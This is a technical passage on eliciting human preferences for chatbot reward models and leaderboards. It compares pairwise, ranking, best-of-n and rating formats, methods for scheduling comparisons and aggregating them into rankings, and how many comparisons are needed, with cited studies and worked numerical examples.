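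| Willingness to pay | 6 to 10% more time | Sums are proportional to gaps | Ratios of gaps; only their order if the sums are distorted |
| Rankings with a few value questions | Dozens of questions per person for large sets | Values are roughly accurate and have a common zero | An option within a constant factor of the best |

Whether to use bundles or stated sums depends on what the designer has to decide. To choose between two finished models, she needs to know only which one raters prefer in total, and they answer that directly when they choose between bundles. To train a reward model, she needs information about thousands of separate answers, and of the remedies here, only stated sums have been collected on that scale for chatbots. She can then check the sums by asking raters to choose between bundles of answers they have already priced. If their choices regularly contradict the totals,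 she should keep only the order of the sums.

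## Choosing between pairs, rankings, best-of-n choices and ratings

Questions about gambles, bundles or money take effort, so most of a large dataset will consist of simpler judgments. Suppose a chatbot has written four answers, A to D, to the question about cooked rice. A designer can show a rater two of them and record which she prefers, show her all four and record her favorite, ask her to rank all four, or show them one at a time and record a score for each. In the first three formats, she judges the answers side by side, so she applies the same standard to each answer she sees, even if her standard changes from day to day.

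### When each format is valid

If a rater makes no mistakes, applying the same strictly increasing function to all her utilities leaves every paired comparison unchanged. Her rankings and best-of-n choices do not change either, because paired comparisons determine both. The function can differ between raters, and even between questions for the same rater, as long as the same function applies to every output within a question.

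Scores are easier to distort. If a rater gives one answer a 4 in the morning, then becomes stricter and gives a better answer a 3 in the evening, her scores put the two in the wrong order. One rater's scores are sure to give the right order only if her g stays the same throughout.

In practice, people often use rating scales inconsistently. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowd workers rate how positive or negative words and phrases were on a nine-point scale. When 180 terms came up again minutes or days later, workers changed their score 37% of the time, by 1.27 points on average. Professionals are inconsistent too. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had translators mark errors in pairs of English translations of the same Chinese text. When both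 translations contained the same error, translators who saw one translation at a time marked it consistently in 27% of cases, compared with 68% for translators who saw the two side by side.

Noise complicates a best-of-n choice more than it does a paired comparison. The usual model is that the rater perceives each output's utility plus a random error and picks the output with the highest total. If the errors are independent and identically distributed, a better output gets at least as many picks as a worse one, whatever the distribution:

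1. Let a be better than b, and take any set of errors for which b wins.
2. Swap the errors of a and b. Now a's total is higher than b's winning total was, so a beats every other output. And b's total is lower than a's losing total was, so b cannot win.
3. The swapped errors are exactly as likely as the original ones. For every way that b can win, there is therefore an equally likely way for a to win.

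The same swap shows that a noisy ranking puts a above b at least as often as below it. This argument doesn't need a specific formula for the choice probabilities. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options, is a special case where the chance of picking output i is e^(u(i)) divided by the sum of e^(u(j)) over all the outputs shown.

It does need errors of the same kind for every output. Suppose A is short and has a utility of 1, which every rater perceives accurately. B, C and D are long and technical and have a utility of 0, but raters perceive each as worth 3 with probability 0.4 and −2 with probability 0.6. Their errors average zero, and A beats each of them in 60% of paired comparisons. In a choice among all four, A wins only if the other three all look bad, which happens 21.6% of the time. B, C and D each win 26.1% of the time, so the best output is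 chosen least often. With seven such competitors, A wins 2.8% of the time and each of the others wins 13.9%. Long lists favor outputs that people misjudge, because one of them is likely to look much better than it is.

The model also assumes that the other options shown do not change how good an output looks, which is often false for people. Even when this assumption holds, how often an output is picked depends on the other options in the set. A designer should therefore compare two outputs' pick rates only within the same set, or over sets drawn at random.

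### How much one answer can tell

An answer with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits of information, and less if some values are more likely than others. The table gives this limit for each format when a rater judges four outputs. It includes best-worst scaling, in which the rater picks the best and the worst output. Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared this format with ratings.

| Format | Possible answers | Most information | Comparisons implied, out of six | Most information per output read |
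|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 2 | 1 bit | 1 | 0.5 bits |
| Top pick of four | 4 | 2 bits | 3 | 0.5 bits |
| Best and worst of four | 12 | 3.6 bits | 5 | 0.9 bits |
| Full ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 bits | 6 | 1.1 bits |

The last column matters for long chatbot answers, because reading them takes most of the rater's time. Picking the best of four answers then has no advantage over comparing two separate pairs, but ranking all four can give more than twice as much information for the same amount of reading.

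A ranking of four responses implies six pairwise comparisons, which carry less than one bit each on average because they depend on one another. A rater who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C, so only 24 of the 64 outcomes that six independent comparisons could have are rankings.

Noise lowers the limits further. If two answers are equally likely to be the better one, a rater who is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits about which is better, and a rater who is right 75% of the time provides 0.19 bits.

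In the larger formats, one mistake can also affect several comparisons. A rater who misreads A and picks it as her favorite gets A's comparisons with B, C and D all wrong. An analyst who counts these as three independent votes will be overconfident. Suppose the four answers are equally good and raters pick at random. If A gets +1 for each implied win and −1 for each implied loss, it scores +3 on a quarter of the questions and −1 on the rest, so the variance of its score is 3 per question. The same number of independent comparisons would give a variance of 1.5. The analyst should therefore treat each question, not each implied comparison, as one observation when calculating margins of error.

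In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) study raters who pick the best of m items, assuming a response function of known shape. They prove that for a fixed m, the squared error in the estimated utilities falls in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as it does for pairs, so m changes the error only by a constant factor. They also cite psychological research on how few items people can hold in mind, including a recommendation to offer no more than seven options. That research concerns options in general, and the limit for full-page answers is probably lower.

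### Ties and graded answers

Raters often find two answers equally good. If the form lets them record a tie, the analyst can drop it or count it as half a win for each side. Both rules give the same winner for a single pair, but they can give different ones when win rates are averaged across prompts. Suppose model M has 2 wins, no losses and 98 ties against its rival on one prompt, and 40 wins and 60 losses on another. If the analyst drops the ties, M's win rates are 100% and 40%, which average 70%. Counting them as half-wins gives 51% and 40%, which average 45.5%.

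Neither rule is wrong, because if a rater calls a tie whenever she perceives a difference below some threshold, her win rate rises with the utility gap under both. But each rule gives a different monotone link, and averages over prompts depend on the link. A designer should therefore record ties separately and check whether the conclusion holds under both rules.

Raters differ a lot in when they call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), annotators compared 120 pairs of chatbot answers, and the researchers kept the judgments of five annotators. Among those five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a definite preference. When two annotators both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

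Some forms also offer grades such as "slightly better" and "much better". Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, point out that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models collected four grades, then treated the top two as the same and discarded the rest. To avoid this waste, they propose turning the grades into numbers, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "same", and training the reward model on these instead of on wins and losses. Their method requires the average number for a pair to equal the share of the population that prefers the first answer.

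That condition fails if raters use the grades to report how strongly they feel. Suppose 80% of people find A slightly better than B, and 20% find B clearly better. The average grade is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6, although 80% prefer A. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. This gives the number a definite meaning, but raters must then predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own.

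A monotone-robust protocol can treat the grades as ordered categories without assigning numbers to them. If a rater's thresholds stay fixed, an improvement she calls "much better" seems larger to her than one she calls "slightly better". This gives the same information as a gap question, but she reads only two answers at a time. Two improvements with the same grade remain unordered, and if her thresholds move, only the direction of each preference is reliable.

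### Ratings from people with different scales

A rating can show whether two answers are both excellent or both useless, which a comparison cannot. Ratings also require less planning, since the designer can collect a score for each new output without choosing another to compare it with. But different people use the same scale differently.

Analysts often assume that each rater's scores are shifted or stretched by a fixed amount, and try to undo this. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote the program chair of a large machine learning conference, who tried this on reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful". Many researchers therefore keep only the order of each reviewer's scores. Wang and Shah ask whether the scores contain any information beyond their order if each reviewer's scale can be any strictly increasing function, even one chosen by an adversary.

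In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, and a coin toss decides who gets which. Neither reviewer has ranked anything, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess and is right half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule is always better than guessing:

1. Let both items have values between 0 and 1. Reviewer 1 reports the true value, while reviewer 2 adds 1 to it. Reviewer 2 always gives the higher score, so choosing the item with the higher score is right only when the coin toss gives the better item to reviewer 2.
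2. Any other deterministic rule must sometimes choose the item with the lower score. The adversary can pick a case where this happens and give both reviewers the same scale, so that the item with the higher score really is better. The rule is then wrong for at least one of the two coin-toss results.

A randomized rule is always better than guessing. It chooses the item with the higher score with probability (1 + w)/2, where w rises with the difference d between the scores. Wang and Shah suggest w = d/(1 + d), among other functions.

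Suppose the better item is worth 0.8 and the other 0.3, and the same two reviewers rate them, one accurately and one adding 1.

| Who scores the better item | Score of better item | Score of worse item | w | Chance of choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reviewer | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.33 | 33% |
| Lenient reviewer | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 80% |

The average is 56.7%. When the higher score is wrong, the leniency and the true difference partly cancel, so the scores are close and the rule's confidence is lower. When the higher score is right, the two add up, so the scores are further apart.

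This works for any two increasing scales. Let L and M be the better item's lead in score under the two coin-toss results, where a negative lead means that it scored lower. L + M is the sum of the two reviewers' own score differences, f₁(better) − f₁(worse) and f₂(better) − f₂(worse). Both differences are positive, so M is greater than −L. The rule's chance of choosing correctly rises with the lead, and its chances at L and −L add up to 1. Its chances at L and M therefore add up to more than 1, so their average is more than one half.

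The gain can be tiny. If the lenient reviewer adds 100 instead of 1, the chance of choosing correctly in the example falls to 50.002%. In Wang and Shah's simulations, with a bias of 1 and item values drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing, so it was right about 54.5% of the time. When reviewers are accurate, the rule makes about 25% fewer errors than guessing, while choosing the higher score would always be right.

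Adding reviewers does not fix the usual methods in the worst case. For any even number of reviewers, there are scales for which comparing the means or medians of the scores, or counting which item wins more matched pairs of scores, does no better than guessing. Wang and Shah instead match the reviewers in pairs, apply the randomized rule to each pair, and take a majority vote. If every pair were like the one in the table, a 95% chance of choosing correctly would take about 150 pairs. A single reviewer who scored both items would get the order right, because both scores would pass through the same function.

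In the worst case, one reviewer's bias can outweigh everyone else's combined, however many reviewers there are. Many real rating tasks are less harsh. Suppose a designer draws many raters at random from one population, randomly assigns each of them A or B to rate, and uses a five-point scale. If everyone thinks A is better, each rater would score A at least as high as B, so A's expected average is at least as high, and strictly higher if some raters would score the two differently. With enough raters, comparing the ordinary averages then identifies the better answer, even if no two people use the scale in the same way. Bond and Lang's objection applies once some people prefer A and others prefer B, because the result then depends on how many points each person would put between the two.

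### Ratings and comparisons in experiments

Shah and colleagues ran seven online experiments, each with 100 workers randomly assigned to give numbers or compare items. Comparing was faster in all seven, with a median time between 44% and 73% of that for giving numbers. In six of the seven, direct comparisons also had fewer errors than comparisons derived from the numbers. The difference was largest for the areas of circles (6% against 17%). The exception was judging advertising tag-lines, which has no right answer, so the researchers counted disagreements between workers as errors. The error rate there was 44% for comparisons and 42% for ratings.

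They also pooled the answers of five workers at a time in three of the experiments. Comparisons gave a more accurate order than ratings in all three. Comparisons also gave better estimates of the distances between cities and the pitch of piano notes, but ratings gave very slightly better estimates of the number of spelling mistakes.

Newer studies are small. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), five people took 25.3 seconds to rate a piece of abstract art and 13.9 seconds to compare two. Comparisons were also faster in the study's other condition, though they were more accurate for some people and less accurate for others. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged how well captions matched images. Any two people agreed on 95% of comparisons on average, while their ratings had a correlation of 0.65. These figures are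 hard to compare because most of the compared pairs differed by about two points or more on a five-point scale and were easy to judge.

Song and colleagues' translators had a harder task because the researchers had deliberately paired systems of similar quality. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement for Chinese–English was 0.22 when translators marked errors in one translation at a time and 0.24 when they chose the better of two. For English–German, it was 0.23 and 0.24. The researchers estimated that choosing cost about a third less, but it produced ties in 16% to 19% of cases, compared with about 7% for error marking. They had collected the one-at-a-time data a year earlier, so small differences may have other causes. In this study, showing translations side by side did little for agreement between people, though it made each person's error marking much more consistent.

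Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with ratings by splitting each method's answers into random halves and correlating the two halves' rankings of 3,207 terms. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many answers as ratings to reach 0.95. But each of its questions showed four terms, so workers read 12 terms for every 10 that the ratings required. The extra reading hardly matters for single words, but for long chatbot responses it would cancel the benefit of needing fewer answers. Best-worst scaling had the greatest advantage on difficult items. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", its correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.17 for ratings.

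In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) used repeated rounds of best-worst scaling to produce a robust ranking, but found this too expensive for large tasks. They used that ranking as a standard for finding cheaper rating methods.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports that ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers disagree on nearly 60% of pairs. In most of these disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a preference, which happened in 45% of the 500 pairs that people judged. The formats favored opposite answers in only 14% of the 500, though that is still about a third of the pairs in which both produced a preference. Different people supplied the ratings and the comparisons, so some of these reversals must reflect ordinary disagreement between people.

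Some disagreements between ratings and comparisons seem to have another cause. When the researchers asked annotators to explain their answers, those making comparisons liked one response for being dense with information, while those giving ratings penalized it for the same reason. No monotone function can explain this, because the two groups were judging by different standards. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) found a similar pattern in crowdsourced data, where direct comparisons differed more from those derived from ratings when the task was more subjective.

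The format can also affect which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained version won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained version 39.2%. When people gave ratings instead, the two were less than a percentage point apart. A developer who trains and evaluates with the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

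People did not favor longer answers in either format in this study. Preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings did not rise with length. But all the answers were short, so a preference for length could still appear among longer ones.

### A choice guide

| What the designer needs | Format | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| The better of two long answers | Pair, with ties recorded | The better answer wins more often than it loses |
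| The best of several outputs that are quick to inspect, such as images | Top pick from a small set | Errors are alike for all outputs, and the other options do not change how good an output looks |
| The order of several answers that the rater will read anyway | Full ranking of about four, or best and worst if ranking is tedious | The rater applies one standard to the whole set |
| A rough idea of which improvements are large | Graded comparison | Each rater keeps her thresholds fixed |
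| Whether an answer is acceptable at all | Rating with a described threshold | Raters understand the threshold in the same way |
| The better of two outputs when nobody can see both | Ratings from many randomly assigned raters | Raters mostly agree on which is better, and no few of them dominate the average |

A designer who needs both an order and a quality standard can ask the rater to rank four answers and then draw a line below the last acceptable one. There are 24 possible orders and five places for the line, so the rater's response can carry up to 6.9 bits, compared with 4.6 for the ranking alone, with no extra reading. The rankings are still valid if raters draw the line in different places.

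## Scheduling comparisons and computing a ranking

A designer using paired comparisons must decide which pairs of items to show, when to stop, and how to turn the wins and losses into a ranking. The items may be answers to one prompt or whole models. The best schedule depends on whether she wants a full ranking or only the best item, how often raters make mistakes, and which interpretation of "monotone" she assumes.

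### Random pairs and win counting

The simplest procedure is to show raters pairs drawn at random and rank the items by the number of comparisons they win. An item's count then estimates its win rate, the probability that it beats a randomly drawn rival. As Shah and Wainwright (2015) note in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, strong stochastic transitivity (reading (b)) makes the order of win rates agree with the order of utilities:

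1. Let a be at least as good as b. By definition, a beats every third item at least as often as b does.
2. In comparisons between the two, a wins at least half the time, so a's record against b is at least as good as b's record against a.
3. Averaging over all rivals, a's win rate is at least as high as b's. If one item has a strictly higher win rate than another, it must therefore be the better item.

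The proof doesn't depend on the shape of any link, but it fails under reading (c), where each pair may have its own link. Suppose a has the highest utility but is hard to compare with b or c, so it beats each of them only 55% of the time, while b beats c 95% of the time. Then a's win rate is 55%, lower than b's 70%.

Win counting also requires every item to face the same mix of opponents. The table below gives the true choice probabilities for four items. In the uneven schedule, raters compare A with B 180 times, C with D 180 times, and each of the other four pairs 10 times.

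| Item | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Beats D | True win rate | Share of comparisons won in the uneven schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 70% | 90% | 73.3% | 62.0% |
| B | 40% | – | 60% | 80% | 60.0% | 43.0% |
| C | 30% | 40% | – | 70% | 46.7% | 66.5% |
| D | 10% | 20% | 30% | – | 20.0% | 28.5% |

Each item takes part in 200 comparisons, but C ranks first because most of its comparisons are against D. The designer can correct this by calculating how often each item beats each rival and averaging those frequencies with equal weights. However, A's estimated win rate then depends heavily on two pairs with only 10 answers each, so its standard error is 5.9 percentage points, compared with 3.0 if the same 400 comparisons had been spread evenly.

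Purely random pairing can also leave items out. If a designer draws 114 random pairs from 100 items, about ten items will never appear. She can avoid this by shuffling the items, pairing them off, and reshuffling for the next round.

The same method works for other formats. *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* (2022) counts how often people pick each item from a larger set, and *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (2022) adds up scores from rankings of several items at a time, without assuming a parametric model. These counts also need balanced sets.

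### Active ranking

To find the top k items, win counting needs a number of comparisons that grows with the inverse square of the gap in win rate between items k and k + 1. If those two are close, a random schedule keeps asking about all the other items too, long after their places are clear. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, give an algorithm that stops asking about an item once its place is settled. To find the top k of n items, it works in rounds:

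1. Compare each undecided item with an opponent drawn at random from all the other items, including those already decided. Update the undecided item's win rate.
2. Sort the undecided items by win rate, and let k′ be the number of places still open in the top group.
3. If an item's win rate exceeds that of the undecided item in position k′ + 1 by more than a margin, put it in the top group. If its win rate is below that of the item in position k′ by more than the margin, put it in the bottom group.
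4. Stop when no item is undecided.

Decided items must stay available as opponents because an item's win rate is defined against the whole set. If weak items dropped out, the remaining items would face harder opponents and their win rates would change.

In the proof, the margin after t rounds is 4α, where

α = √(log(125·n·log(1.12t)/δ) / t)

and δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated win rate stays within α of the truth in every round. The margin has to be four times as large because the item's own estimate and the boundary item's can each be off by α, and noise may have put the wrong item at the boundary, which can add another 2α. Since the guarantee covers all rounds at once, the designer can look at the results as often as she likes. She can also collect answers in batches from many raters and check only after each batch. Ordinary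 95% intervals would not allow repeated checking, because each look is another chance to stop on a fluke.

As an example, we can run the algorithm on the four items from the table above to find the top two, with δ = 0.1. For simplicity, we assume the observed win rates always equal the true ones. We use a narrower margin, √(log((n/3)(log t + 1)/δ)/t), which Heckel and colleagues tested in simulations.

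| Round | Margin | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.615 | No gap is large enough, so all four items stay |
| 26 | 0.394 | D is 0.400 behind B, which is second, so D goes into the bottom group |
| 60 | 0.265 | A is 0.267 ahead of C, which is third, so A goes into the top group |
| 252 | 0.1331 | B is 0.1333 ahead of C, so B goes into the top group and C into the bottom |

D takes 26 comparisons, A takes 60, and B and C take 252 each, for a total of 590. Continuing with all four items until round 252 would have taken 1,008. With the margin from the proof, the total would be about 22,800, which is more than most designers could collect. The narrower margin used here kept errors within the chosen limit in simulations with five items, but the proof doesn't cover it.

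How much adaptive scheduling reduces the number of comparisons depends on how the win rates are spread out. There is no reduction if all the top items share one win rate and all the others share another. If the win rates are evenly spaced, adaptive scheduling can reduce the number of comparisons by a factor roughly as large as the number of items. Heckel and colleagues looked at win rates from two online surveys, one on environmental proposals for New York City and one on education proposals for the OECD, and concluded that an adaptive schedule would have needed far fewer answers.

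The algorithm can also sort items into more than two groups, or rank all of them, by applying the same test at every boundary. It guarantees the order of win rates without any transitivity condition, but a designer needs reading (b) to conclude that this is also the order of utilities.

### Knockouts, round robins and sorting

A designer who needs only the best item can run a knockout tournament, pairing off the items, eliminating the losers, and repeating until one remains. With eight items, the best has to win three matches. If it wins each with probability 0.7, a knockout with one comparison per match finds it 0.7³ ≈ 34% of the time.

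Matches are more reliable when they include more comparisons. In a best-of-five match, the best item wins with probability 0.837, so it wins the tournament 59% of the time. Stopping each match as soon as one item has three wins gives the same result with fewer comparisons. In a round robin, raters compare every pair once, and the item with the most wins ranks first. The last two rows of the table assume that the other seven items are equally good, and that the round robin breaks ties for first place at random.

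| Design for eight items | Comparisons | Chance of finding the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout, one comparison per match | 7 | 34% |
| Knockout, best of five, all five played | 35 | 59% |
| Knockout, best of five, stopping at three wins | about 28 on average | 59% |
| Round robin | 28 | 43% |

For the same 28 comparisons, the knockout is better at finding the best item because it stops comparing items that have lost. The round robin also estimates every item's win rate, while a knockout gives little information about the rest of the order. Even if raters never make mistakes, a random draw puts the two best of eight items in the same half 43% of the time, which eliminates the second-best before the final.

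Knockouts also suit a monotone-robust protocol because they rely only on the better item winning more than half of its comparisons with each rival. With long enough matches, they find the best item even under reading (c). In the example with a, b and c, a would win both its matches, although b has the higher win rate. But when the better item wins 55% of comparisons, a match needs about 270 independent answers for that item to have a 95% chance of winning.

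If raters are almost always right, sorting needs the fewest comparisons to produce a complete order. The designer builds a sorted list one item at a time, comparing each new item with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This takes at most 17 comparisons for eight items and 573 for 100, whereas a round robin takes 28 and 4,950.

One wrong answer can send an item into the wrong half of the list, and later comparisons don't correct the mistake. If raters are right 90% of the time, the chance that all 17 answers are right is only 17%. If the designer asks each question five times and follows the majority, the total rises to 85 answers, and the chance that all 17 majority answers are right is 86%. The repetitions have to be independent, which usually means asking different people.

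Heckel and colleagues acknowledge that their active algorithm is wasteful when raters hardly ever err. With 100 items and perfect raters, two items next to each other in the ranking have the same results against every other item, so their win rates differ by only about one percentage point. The algorithm needs thousands of comparisons to detect that difference, although comparing the two items directly once would show which ranks higher.

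### Estimating the whole table of win probabilities

A ranking shows that A is better than B but not whether A wins 51% or 99% of the time. A designer may need the probabilities, for example to predict how raters will judge a pair they have rarely compared. A Bradley–Terry fit estimates the probability for every pair by assuming a logistic curve. Isotonic fitting assumes only strong stochastic transitivity.

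The designer arranges the items from best to worst along both sides of the table, so that each row shows how often one item beats each of the others. Under reading (b), probabilities never fall moving right along a row, toward weaker opponents, and never rise moving down a column, toward weaker items. Given the order, the designer looks for the table that satisfies these constraints and has the smallest total squared difference from the observed frequencies.

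For example, suppose that in samples of equal size A beats D 85% of the time, B beats D 90% of the time, and the other frequencies are as in the four-item table. A should beat D at least as often as B does, so the fit replaces both figures with their average, 87.5%, and changes nothing else. Standard software solves such problems quickly.

Finding the order is the hard part. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and the best fit overall requires the best order. Shah and colleagues suspect that no fast algorithm can find it in general, and they analyze two alternatives:

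- **Singular-value thresholding** breaks the table of results down into a sum of simple patterns and shrinks or removes the weak ones, which are mostly noise. It is fast, but less accurate in the worst case, and the resulting table may violate the order constraints.
- **A two-step method** finds the order that disagrees with the fewest observed results, then fits the table to it. This is nearly as accurate as possible if no pair is close to 50–50. But the known algorithm for the first step is too slow to use on sets of any reasonable size, and the method can do badly when some pairs are close.

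A designer could instead sort the items by win count and then fit the table. In the worst case, this is also less accurate than the best possible method, because a win count gives every opponent equal weight, even those whose results don't help to rank the items. Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen (2023), in *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time*, improve on it by choosing which opponents to count. Suppose their algorithm has placed a group of items between a stronger group and a weaker one. If both the stronger and the weaker items beat opponent Z about 99% of the time, every item in the middle must do so too. Comparisons with Z can't help to rank the middle group, so the algorithm ignores them and gives more weight to opponents against whom the results vary.

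With one comparison per pair, the total squared error over the table grows with the number of items, n, at the rates below, ignoring logarithms. The last column also ignores constants, so only the ratios between its figures are meaningful.

| Method | Growth of worst-case error | For 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, with unlimited computation | n | 100 |
| Pilliat and colleagues' fast algorithm | n^(7/6) | 215 |
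| Singular-value thresholding | n^(3/2) | 1,000 |

No one knows whether a fast algorithm can reach the first row. *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2025) reports that researchers have conjectured that none can. But they had made the same conjecture about a more general problem, in which the constraints apply only to columns, and Pilliat and colleagues disproved that one.

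For a few dozen models with many votes per pair, these differences matter little, and sorting by win rate before the isotonic fit is a sensible default. However, the fit needs reading (b) to hold. Shah and colleagues prove that under weaker transitivity conditions, even the best estimate of the table can be almost as inaccurate as one that assumes nothing about the probabilities.

### Borda, Copeland and Condorcet winners

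If strong stochastic transitivity holds and no pair is tied, the best item beats every rival more than half the time and also has the highest win rate. If it fails, different definitions of "best" can pick different items. A Condorcet winner beats every other item in more than half of their comparisons. A Copeland winner beats the largest number of rivals in this sense, whatever the margins. The Borda winner has the highest win rate. (Shah and Wainwright call their method "Copeland counting", but it counts total wins and therefore looks for the Borda winner.)

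| Item | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Beats D | Beats E | Win rate | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 45% | 52.5% | 3 |
| B | 45% | – | 90% | 90% | 45% | 67.5% | 2 |
| C | 45% | 10% | – | 55% | 55% | 41.3% | 2 |
| D | 45% | 10% | 45% | – | 55% | 38.8% | 1 |
| E | 55% | 55% | 45% | 45% | – | 50.0% | 2 |

A is the Copeland winner and B is the Borda winner. There is no Condorcet winner, because even A loses to E. The results contain a cycle (A beats C, C beats E, and E beats A), so no order of the five items agrees with every majority.

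Without E, A would beat every other option and become the Condorcet winner, but B would still have the highest win rate. One person's answers could follow this pattern under reading (c) if A were hard to compare with the others. A would then have the highest utility, so a designer who assumes only reading (c) should look for a Condorcet winner and ignore win rates.

Win rates also depend on which other items are in the set. Suppose the designer adds an item F that E beats 90% of the time and A beats 55% of the time. E's win rate rises to 58% and A's to 53%, so E overtakes A even though how often each beats the other hasn't changed. But a Condorcet winner remains one when the designer adds an item that loses to it.

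The drawback of Condorcet and Copeland winners is that the designer has to know which item wins each pair. If one item wins 51% of the time, the designer needs about 6,800 answers for a 95% chance that the observed majority is right. A win rate averages over all rivals, so an error about one close pair hardly affects it.

When there is a cycle, a designer can also use the ranked-pairs voting rule, which accepts majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes this rule among its options for ranking language models, along with Borda, Copeland and several Bradley–Terry variants. A cycle in pooled answers may reflect disagreement between people, in which case there is no shared order for any rule to recover.

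### What public leaderboards do

The best-known public leaderboard for chatbots is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), users ask their own questions and vote before they learn which two models answered. Arena lists a model only after at least 1,000 votes, under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

Because the site can show new and leading models more often, some models may face tougher opponents than others. Arena deals with this by fitting a reweighted Bradley–Terry model. In the formula given by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, the scores θ maximize

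Σ (1/P(x,y)) · log σ(θ_x − θ_y),

where the sum runs over all votes, x is the winner and y the loser, and P(x,y) is how often the site shows that pair. A vote on a rare pair therefore counts for more than a vote on a common one.

The weights are useful in a monotone-robust protocol because they give every pair the same total influence, and a Bradley–Terry fit then ranks items by win rate, as explained earlier. If raters have compared every pair, the reweighted scores therefore follow the Borda order, and only the distances between scores depend on the logistic curve. Arena states that reweighting keeps its scores unbiased however it samples the models. Reweighting does remove the effect of showing some pairs more often, but the order still depends on which models are in the pool.

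Arena's corrections for bias rely more heavily on the logistic curve. LMArena's published code includes an extension of Bradley–Terry that adjusts for the style of an answer. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two more corrections, introduced in May 2026 when the site began counting votes from direct chats that it had turned into comparisons. In these votes, users favored the model on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena estimates each bias as a fixed amount added to the difference in scores. A different curve would give a different correction from the same votes, which could change the order of two closely matched models. A designer who controls the schedule can avoid most of the position problem by randomizing which answer appears on the left and balancing the two positions within each pair.

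Reweighting also made Arena's confidence intervals wider. To show the uncertainty, Arena reports a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. If three models have intervals of 1500–1510, 1495–1505 and 1480–1490, the first two could each rank first or second, and the last ranks third.

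Some of Arena's newer rankings don't rely on direct votes alone. Since June 2026 it has ranked AI agents partly by users' behavior, such as whether they download a file or ask the agent to try again. According to its *Product Changelog* (2026), Arena has also ranked models since July using reward models based on millions of user preferences. These rankings depend on the assumptions made in training the reward models.

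No leaderboard that uses only a table of pairwise results can show how preferences are divided among users. Haghtalab and colleagues illustrate this with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In another, users have ten different rankings that together produce the same pairwise results, so both populations get the leaderboard a, b, c, d, e, f. The top three include every user's favorite in the second population, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

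Under one proposed standard, no more than about 1/k of users may prefer any single model outside the top k to all k models in it. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which exceeds one third. The algorithm proposed with this standard meets it up to a constant factor, but needs several comparisons from each user, and that number grows roughly with k. The Arena votes analyzed in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) do not identify the voter, so an analyst can't tell afterward which comparisons came from the same user.

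## How many comparisons robustness costs

A designer who doesn't assume a link function gives up information, but often she needs no more answers. Finding the better of two outputs takes the same number of answers with or without the assumption. But predicting how often one output beats another can take many times more answers without it when few raters have compared the two.

### One pair

Suppose a beats b with probability M, which is above one half, and the designer collects Q independent answers and follows the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

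P(b gets at least half the answers) ≤ e^(−2Q(M − 1/2)²).

For 95% confidence, Q must therefore be at least log(20)/(2(M − 1/2)²). The inequality is cautious, and the majority reaches 95% with less than half as many answers:

| True win probability M | Answers required by Hoeffding's inequality | Answers actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 24 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 150 | about 65 |
| 0.55 | 600 | about 270 |
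| 0.51 | 15,000 | about 6,800 |

Heckel and colleagues introduce their ranking results with this case, but they drop a factor of four when they restate the bound in terms of the gap between the two items' win rates. A designer who used the restated bound at M = 0.6 would stop after about 37 answers, when the majority is right only 89% of the time.

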